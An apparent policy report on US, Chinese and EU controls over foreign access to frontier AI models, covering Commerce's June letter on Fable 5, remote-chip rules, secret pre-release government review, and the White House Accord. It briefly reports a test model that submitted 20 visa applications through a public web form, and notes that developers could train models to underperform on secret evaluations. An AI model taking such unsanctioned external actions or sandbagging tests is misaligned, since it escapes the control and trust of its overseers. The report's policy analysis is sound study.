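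Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could be the controlled technology. If Fable gives someone in another country the information needed to build a hacking tool that the EAR control, its answer has carried controlled information abroad, whether or not the model itself is controlled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) objects that the letter named the models, not any class of answers, and did not say which controlled products the answers would help to make. It adds that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

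These objections seem right about the letter. But the idea matters for safety evidence. If the export is the dangerous answer, a classifier that blocks the answer also prevents the export, so a test of the classifier would be evidence about whether the developer was complying with the law. Rozenshtein says the case for banning all foreign access on these grounds depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. But if access itself is the export, the quality of a developer's filters doesn't affect whether it needs a licence.

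### Does an answer release the model?

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling remote computing is not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. Its reasoning, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these two opinions and a third from 2011, and that all three are still on the BIS website.

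BIS took a similar view of software that a company hosts on an American server. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a foreigner may use it remotely without an export taking place, provided that they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary use of Fable fits this description closely. A customer in Madrid who asks for help with a contract receives text about the contract and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review adds that in a 2016 rule BIS treated a release as something that reveals the technology, so even briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release.

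The opinions do not settle the matter. BIS wrote them years before anyone sold access to a frontier model, and an agency can change its interpretation if it gives adequate reasons. They also allow for cases where an answer contains controlled technology. But a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to abandon a position that a whole industry has relied on, and the published extracts do not explain the change.

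Commerce could instead cite the risk of distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, use distillation to extract its models' abilities. Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing models with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

This reply is stronger for foreign users inside the United States than for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. A simpler objection is that distillation takes a great many answers. A rival learns practically nothing from one answer about a spreadsheet, so the distillation argument supports limits on bulk querying better than it supports a licence for every foreign user.

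There is also an exception for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible way out for Anthropic. Commerce can treat access to Fable as a release only if using the model online counts as receiving it. But in that case, Anthropic had already released it to the general public on June 9, three days before the letter. Commerce could answer that a service with accounts, terms of use and excluded countries is not freely disseminated. Anthropic could hardly claim the exception for Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use.

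The Remote Access Security Act is further evidence that BIS lacked the power it claimed. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote in mid-November. BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought the statute needed to change. This is embarrassing for the government but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a court would still have to interpret the existing statute.

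### Can a rule about military intelligence cover everyone?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered every foreign person in every country, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities, but says that nobody had ever used these grounds for a worldwide license requirement. Just Security also calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, although it notes that is-informed letters are not new.

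The best defence of the letter's scope is that users can hide who they are. An officer in Beijing might open an account through a company in Malaysia, and Anthropic would see only a Malaysian customer. BIS made a similar argument for the Diffusion Rule, noting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. But BIS published its reasoning for that rule, invited comments and planned to approve most exports to close allies. The letter did not distinguish allies from other countries. Section 744.22(b) is also a strange basis for controlling all exports, since it allows BIS to require a licence for *specific* ones.

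The other ground, section 4817, requires an interagency and public notice process. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked for the technical evaluations behind the military intelligence finding and asked whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

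Commerce probably could not have completed a public notice process in the day between the call from Amazon's chief executive and the letter. The government's best reply is probably that the statute refers to "interim" controls, which would be useless if notice had to come first. Even so, an interim control should eventually lead to a permanent one or expire. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of the list once it has identified the technical features that worry it. All developers would then know what those features were.

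Sanctions law would have been better suited to restricting a service. The Treasury already bars certain cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers many kinds of transaction besides exports. But Harvard Law Review considers this alternative even weaker legally. The act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

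Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on June 15, before the text of the letter was public, though he already doubted that remote use is an export. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review, which both discuss the grounds Lutnick cited, are more sceptical. The claim that an answer releases the model looks weakest because it contradicts Commerce's own published advice. Commerce could defend the other two claims by reading broad provisions broadly.

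### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued over these questions on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. Its complaint said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Lutnick's letter did not cite the emergency powers act, so Legion may have wanted to prevent the government from using it as a second defence.

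NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order against enforcement. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* (2026), Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

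Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, which probably mattered to the case. Because the letter restricted only foreigners, the government could have argued that Anthropic, not the letter, had cut off Legion's American staff, but it could not have argued this about the Canadians.

The court never ruled on any of this. On June 30 Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for the two models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By July 7 Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). The government could therefore argue again that remote use is an export. A letter that imposes controls within hours and lasts under three weeks is difficult to challenge, because the dispute may be over before a judge has read the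 papers.

### Renting the chips

US rules had for some years prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but those companies could apparently rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. In mid-November 2026, BIS released a rule meant to close this gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

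The new section 744.24 applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that such an item is going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

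The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

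With newer hardware, five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system or four of its GB300 exceed the threshold (National Law Review, 2026). For comparison, the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

This is a small amount of computing by frontier standards. An H100 does about half as many operations per second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training, and a training run might use 40% of that peak. At this rate, 758 H100s would need roughly ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that defined an advanced model under entry 4E091. They could still train smaller models, or run an existing one for many customers.

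BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work as a single system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, and the operator runs them as a single pool. The total is about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither site does on its own.

The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents a Chinese company computing power above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. A centre already providing this much computing power to such companies has 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. An exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

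The rule fits the old advisory opinions better than the June letter did, because the licence attaches to an exported physical item. BIS makes having a chip abroad conditional on how it is used, which is a familiar kind of export control. WilmerHale still doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, particularly where BIS seems to be licensing the service itself. National Law Review also observes that the text does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a Virginia data centre, because those chips have never left the country.

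The November rule comes closest to covering remote use of a model when the use is through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says that a data centre may be serving a Chinese company if the data centre's customer trains models for that company or provides models to it. For example, if a Singaporean firm rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a chatbot for a bank in Shanghai, the supplier of the chips could need a licence, even though the bank rents no chips and even if anyone can download the model. The rule would not apply if the same firm served the bank from a data centre in Oregon. Section 744.24 contains no test of what the model can do or how well its safeguards work, so better safety evidence would not change either result.

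### Four cases

An American developer that copies a closed model's weights to a server in London has exported them. Entry 4E091 would have required a licence for a model above the threshold, but BIS would normally have granted it because Britain was on the favoured list. In December 2026 the developer probably needs no licence, unless the EAR restrict the recipient or the intended use, or BIS has sent the developer a letter requiring one. If the London data centre then runs the model for Chinese companies on a large enough scale, section 744.24 may require a licence for the chips, but not for the weights.

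When a student in Lagos uses a model that runs in Oregon, the weights and the chips stay in the United States. Under the advisory opinions, the student has received a service, not an export. But the answer does cross a border, so if it contained controlled technical information, such as part of a restricted weapon design, the ordinary rules for that information could apply. While the June letter was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence before letting the same student use Fable, even for a harmless request such as a recipe.

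If a developer employs a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa and lets her open the weights file, it has probably made a deemed export to Canada. This is uncertain because BIS has never clearly settled whether weights are technology or something closer to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. The developer normally needs no licence today, since sending the same file to Canada would not require one. If she works elsewhere and only types questions into the model, BIS's older guidance suggests that there is no release. The June letter restricted her in both jobs, but would have stopped applying to her if she had become a permanent resident.

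Suppose a developer in Texas posts a model's weights online and an engineer in Shanghai downloads them. The EAR do not cover published software or technology, and entry 4E091 made the same exception. The developer therefore avoids the export rules by giving up control of the model, while a developer that keeps its model behind accounts and classifiers risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's. A developer that had already received such a letter would presumably need permission before posting the weights. The November rule might still limit the engineer's access to rented chips abroad, but only if her company uses them on a large scale.

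## Government testing before release and lists of approved users

The United States has no published rule requiring a licence when a foreigner uses a model online, but officials influence which foreigners get the strongest models. They examine models before release and help developers choose which organisations receive a model early or with fewer safeguards. Both practices are based on one executive order and voluntary agreements, and much of the detail is secret.

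Government testing of AI models before release began before Trump's executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI see new models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since done the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the early agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

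### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending American computer systems. Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models.

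A model is a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold on the classified measure. The NSA's director decides this after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and others. The order doesn't state the threshold. Under the abandoned control on model weights, BIS would have counted the computing operations used in training, whereas under this order officials test what the model can do. Testing is probably a better guide to danger, but outsiders can't check a classified test. The designation, as section 3 describes it, doesn't take safeguards into account, so a model with enough hacking ability would be covered even if it refused nearly every harmful request.

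Section 3 is open to "AI developers" and does not require them to be American. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

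Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the first partners get the model, although press accounts often describe it as ending at the public release. For example, a developer that wants to give a covered model to a group of banks on October 1 could give it to the government on September 1, then release it to the public whenever it chose after the banks had it. A developer that follows every step may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days before it can sell the model widely.

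Foreign customers have the most at stake in the choice of partners. Mondaq points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them, only the general aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These examples are all domestic, and the order does not mention foreign companies or allied governments.

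Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Commerce claimed such powers ten days later, when it wrote to Anthropic under export control law. The letter was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the order but did not breach its wording. Section 5 also rules out any right a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under 3(c) alone.

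### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, an official told Semafor, and went through it with companies on August 4. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Trump's order had classified only the benchmark and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that when asked about the rest, a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would broadcast it to everyone.

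Companies had sent back changes to a draft of the framework, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Even the companies that attended have therefore had to rely largely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and apparently remains unpublished in December.

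Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. In *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they describe a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. "National security risks" seems broader than the hacking ability in Trump's order, so a model good at biology but poor at hacking might qualify. One source told Axios that the government was basically relying on companies to know when they were making a frontier model.

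While the government has a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. Reviewers should learn more about safeguards this way, because developers often add or adjust classifiers late, and an early version might show only what the model can do.

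Open models are exempt, and the framework reportedly states explicitly that it does not restrict them after release. This leaves the same gap as in export law, since a developer can avoid the review by posting a model's weights publicly. The exemption may exist because reviewers can't recall an open model once it is out. But that doesn't explain why it also covers open models that haven't been released yet.

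Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the August meeting accepted the arrangement. But a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text, and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini says it is unclear whether the reason for the secrecy was national security or a wish to avoid outside input.

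Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid being covered. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from the questions which attacks worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to the procedure, since an attacker gains little from knowing how a company applies for review, who decides, or how a hospital in an allied country can become a trusted partner.

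### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, after the order but before the framework was ready. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with the company before the release, but she does not describe the work. On July 21, Google said it had also given officials a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it. Reviews had therefore begun before the government settled its procedure for them, and Semafor wrote that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way.

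On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, the next large release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's own risk classification. Axios describes it as the first model to do so. This was OpenAI's judgement and is separate from the NSA's designation of covered models. The NSA may well have designated Astra too, but no such decision appears to be public.

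OpenAI then released the model in stages. It started on September 3 with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers and business customers over the following days, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak, with looser cyber safeguards.

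OpenAI's division of access to Astra resembles Anthropic's division between Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. A subscriber in Madrid can presumably use Astra to write a contract without the US government reviewing her individually. A Spanish bank that wants Astra to attack its own network, to find vulnerabilities before criminals do, has to get onto a list of approved users. Evidence about safeguards matters a great deal for the subscriber's version but less for the bank's, because the bank wants some of those safeguards removed and OpenAI has to decide whether to trust it.

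It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing Astra's first users. Under section 3 of the order, OpenAI could have asked for help choosing them, but the order did not require it to.

### Getting onto a list from abroad

The best-known list is Anthropic's, for Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that, on the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it was adding 150 organisations. That took the total from roughly 50 to 200.

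Anthropic chose the names and the government reviewed most of them, although no published rule required this review. The dispute over the Korean telecommunications firm suggests that the two sides had no agreed test for disqualifying a partner. The firm had no published standard to cite and no public procedure for contesting officials' suspicions. Officials also have considerable discretion over ordinary export licences, but a foreign buyer can at least look up its country on BIS's chart and check the Entity List for its own name.

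In June, Commerce drew up a second list, the annex of American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 first. Commerce also cleared their foreign employees, so a French engineer could use the model at a listed American bank but not at a bank in Paris.

The August framework may have clarified this for insiders, but not for anyone else. The people who described it to Axios did not know which trusted partners would get models early, or whether foreign governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

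Allied governments can also gain access to a model by testing it. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). Few customers will get the model without those classifiers. But the government's access is for evaluation, and does not entitle a British hospital or ministry to use the model for its own defence.

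A Danish hospital group that wanted access to Mythos 5 today would probably have to ask Anthropic first. If Anthropic agreed, it might submit the group's name to officials, who could object because of intelligence that neither Anthropic nor the group ever saw. The group could offer to log every query, keep the model on a separate network and restrict it to a few vetted staff. These safeguards would be sensible, but they don't count towards approval under any published criterion.

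### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, whose report had led to the June order, did not sign. The Accord is a single page of voluntary promises, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

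Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop a model from hacking or accessing systems its developer did not mean it to reach. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor checks independently, and a board committee reviews whether the company is following the Accord.

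The signatories had no public timetable until December 3, when they met officials and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for the controls and will "aim" to have held the first meeting of its board committee.

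These audits could produce useful evidence about how models behave, but the Accord does not directly affect foreign access. It covers what a model might do by itself and how well the company monitors it, and the published summaries contain no provision on who may use the model or where. The companies also hire their own auditors. This is normal in financial auditing, but financial auditors apply published accounting standards, while these companies are each still writing their own.

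Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer instead of testing a model it sends them. Dario Amodei proposed this and committed Anthropic to it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him. By November 19 OpenAI had some form of the arrangement in place, though Zvi called the evaluators only "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter.

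An evaluator inside the company could see what a government reviewer with a 30-day window would miss, such as a warning sign halfway through training or an internal argument about whether to release. How much the evaluator sees will depend on the access the company grants and on whether the evaluator may publish the findings. The companies made the pledges themselves, and officials have no obvious way to enforce them.

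### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. He said it would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

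The Force's first public act followed an incident at Anthropic. On October 8 the company told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. The Force responded that AI companies must report and fix such incidents as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The August framework had contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, and Congress had passed no law on the subject, so it is unclear what rule a company would break by not reporting an incident.

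The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." According to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) has the full announcement.

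Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the leaders also told companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Such a system might have reduced the chaos in June, when officials learned of the Fable bypass from Amazon's chief executive. Officials would receive similar reports sooner and from more developers, but they would still need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify restricting a model.

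The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate prosecutions involving AI, including misuse by foreign states, and will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutions can punish people who have misused a model or stolen the technology, but they don't settle who may have access.

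### How voluntary the review is

The administration's answer is that the order lets developers choose whether to take part, and section 3 gives officials no power to make them wait for approval. Trump also wrote in the order that his government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Events since June give this answer some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and no second export order against a model appears to have become public.

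Critics reply that developers can hardly feel free to decline. The Next Web argued in August that a classified benchmark, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day government preview together act in practice as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. The law firm Wilson Sonsini argues more narrowly that, without a defined standard or an open record, developers that do take part have little means of contesting a decision that their model is covered. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which reports his comment, cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example.

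The June order is the critics' best evidence. If officials treated the release of Fable 5 as the first test of Trump's order, as Fox Business's sources said, they expected Anthropic to comply with a voluntary procedure that did not yet exist. Developers that remember this will be reluctant to skip the procedure once it exists.

Taking part in the voluntary scheme may not protect a developer from export controls either. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, and Commerce still imposed a licence requirement three days afterwards. Voluntary schemes often attract companies by promising something in return, such as a presumption that those who pass have met their duties. Trump's order contains no such promise. A developer can submit its model, wait 30 days, give it to partners the government favours, and still receive an is-informed letter if someone later finds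 a jailbreak. The unpublished framework might contain some assurance, but Commerce would keep its statutory powers.

The threat is also less certain than it looks. Commerce has carried it out once, on contested legal grounds, in a dispute that was as much about trust as testing. A large developer could challenge a second order in court and might win. Some companies want the government to require more anyway. On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI and independent audits. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's motives mix genuine concern with self-interest, because large American companies can afford reviews more easily than smaller rivals, and the requirements might shut cheap Chinese models out of the US market.

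The review is legally voluntary, but a developer with a very strong model would take a considerable risk by refusing it. Foreign customers are in a weaker position. They have no part in the review, and a developer that wants to please officials can easily drop a few of them from its list of approved users.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would replace this arrangement with a statute. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) remarks that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

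## Controls and responses outside the United States

A government worried about a frontier model can use export law, which governs what leaves the country, or market-entry law, which governs what companies may sell there, wherever they made the product. The two protect different people and call for different evidence. China has drafted the most detailed export rules for AI models, while the European Union has relied mainly on market-entry law.

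### China's catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Companies can export other technologies freely but must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The Ministry of Commerce has revised the list several times since 2001. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the ministry added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US assets.

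In the early summer of 2026, the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, both closed and open-weight. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports this, citing Reuters. The talks took place at about the same time as the American order on Fable 5, but the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

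The ministry published a draft on October 16. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export six of the AI items at all and would need a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. Consultation closed on November 15, and in early December HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

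Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the AI items. The prohibited ones include:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models that a company trains on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then offers as a service
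- high-performance agents for use in defence, core government systems and similar settings

AI tools that find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they meet certain benchmarks. Some chip designs, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, would also need a licence.

The item that matters most for frontier models covers their "core technology", which includes weights, source code and architecture. An exporter would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests. (The Straits Times reads the draft as also requiring that the model was trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, but both law firms treat that as a separate ground for control.)

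One test is 10^26 computing operations in training, the same as in the abandoned American control on weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this figure by October 20. The largest had used about a fifth as much. Another test is two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Four Chinese models had passed it, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

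The remaining test is whether the model ranks in the world's top ten. The draft names no ranking body, and ChinaTalk notes that a high place on any one measure might be enough. The measures include overall performance, worldwide usage and "safety performance" (the Chinese word can also mean security). If the final text keeps this wording, a developer could need a licence because its model is one of the ten safest in the world, whereas Anthropic had to improve its safeguards to get a restriction lifted. Chinese officials presumably regard good safety engineering as know-how that a rival could copy.

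### Four ways of sending a Chinese model abroad

The ministry also addressed whether remote use counts as an export, a question BIS has left unsettled. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners who use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app receive only its answers, so the developer would not need an export licence.

Suppose Alibaba runs a model above the thresholds. If a student in Lagos used it on servers in Hangzhou, that would not be an export. If Alibaba gave the weights to a Nigerian bank to run on its own machines, Alibaba would need a licence. Installing the model in Alibaba's own data centre in Singapore would also be an export, but Alibaba could get an automatic licence because it would still control the servers. A lightweight version that runs on a phone would fall outside the rule, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the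 ministry has not defined this category precisely.

The American order of June did nearly the reverse. It cut off foreigners who only typed questions into a model, while the United States had no control in force on the weights themselves. The Chinese draft would disrupt ordinary foreign users much less, and it fits the usual meaning of an export better. But it would leave distillation through an API unrestricted.

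Chinese developers have won users abroad largely by publishing their weights, and the draft mostly lets them continue. It exempts anything already in the public domain. For new open releases of restricted technology, the ministry promises automatic licences, which should let developers export as soon as they file. These licences do not cover the prohibited items, so a developer presumably could not use one to publish a model built to write malicious code.

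One part of the October announcement took effect immediately and applies until the new catalogue is in force. It requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreigner or let a foreigner take over the company that owns it. ChinaTalk connects the takeover requirement to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue, they could use export law in such a case.

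According to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing by October 22. This suggests that officials were not using registration to block releases, although the account had a strong incentive to publicise successes.

Even so, some developers became more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developers probably had reasons besides the draft. The security firm CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and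 Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models would soon be able to do real harm. Alibaba may also earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away.

A control based on what a model can do encourages developers to remove a dangerous ability, while a test of safeguards encourages them to block its use. Removal is more valuable for an open-weight model, because users can strip out its safeguards. But users may also be able to train the ability back in, so an examiner would have to test for that.

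The ministry's stated aims are to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But nothing in the published terms lets a developer avoid the size or computing test by proving that its model is safe. The recipient's political ties may matter more than such proof. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry promises extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. That promise is in tension with the claim of "non-discrimination" in the state newspaper Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), which defends the draft.

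### The European and British lists

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has a common list of controlled items, but national authorities issue nearly all the licences. The list, which the Commission updated in 2025, has no entry for model weights. It covers software "specially designed or modified" to create, control or deliver certain hacking tools. A general-purpose model such as Fable can write an exploit, but its developer did not specially design it for that, so the entry fits it poorly.

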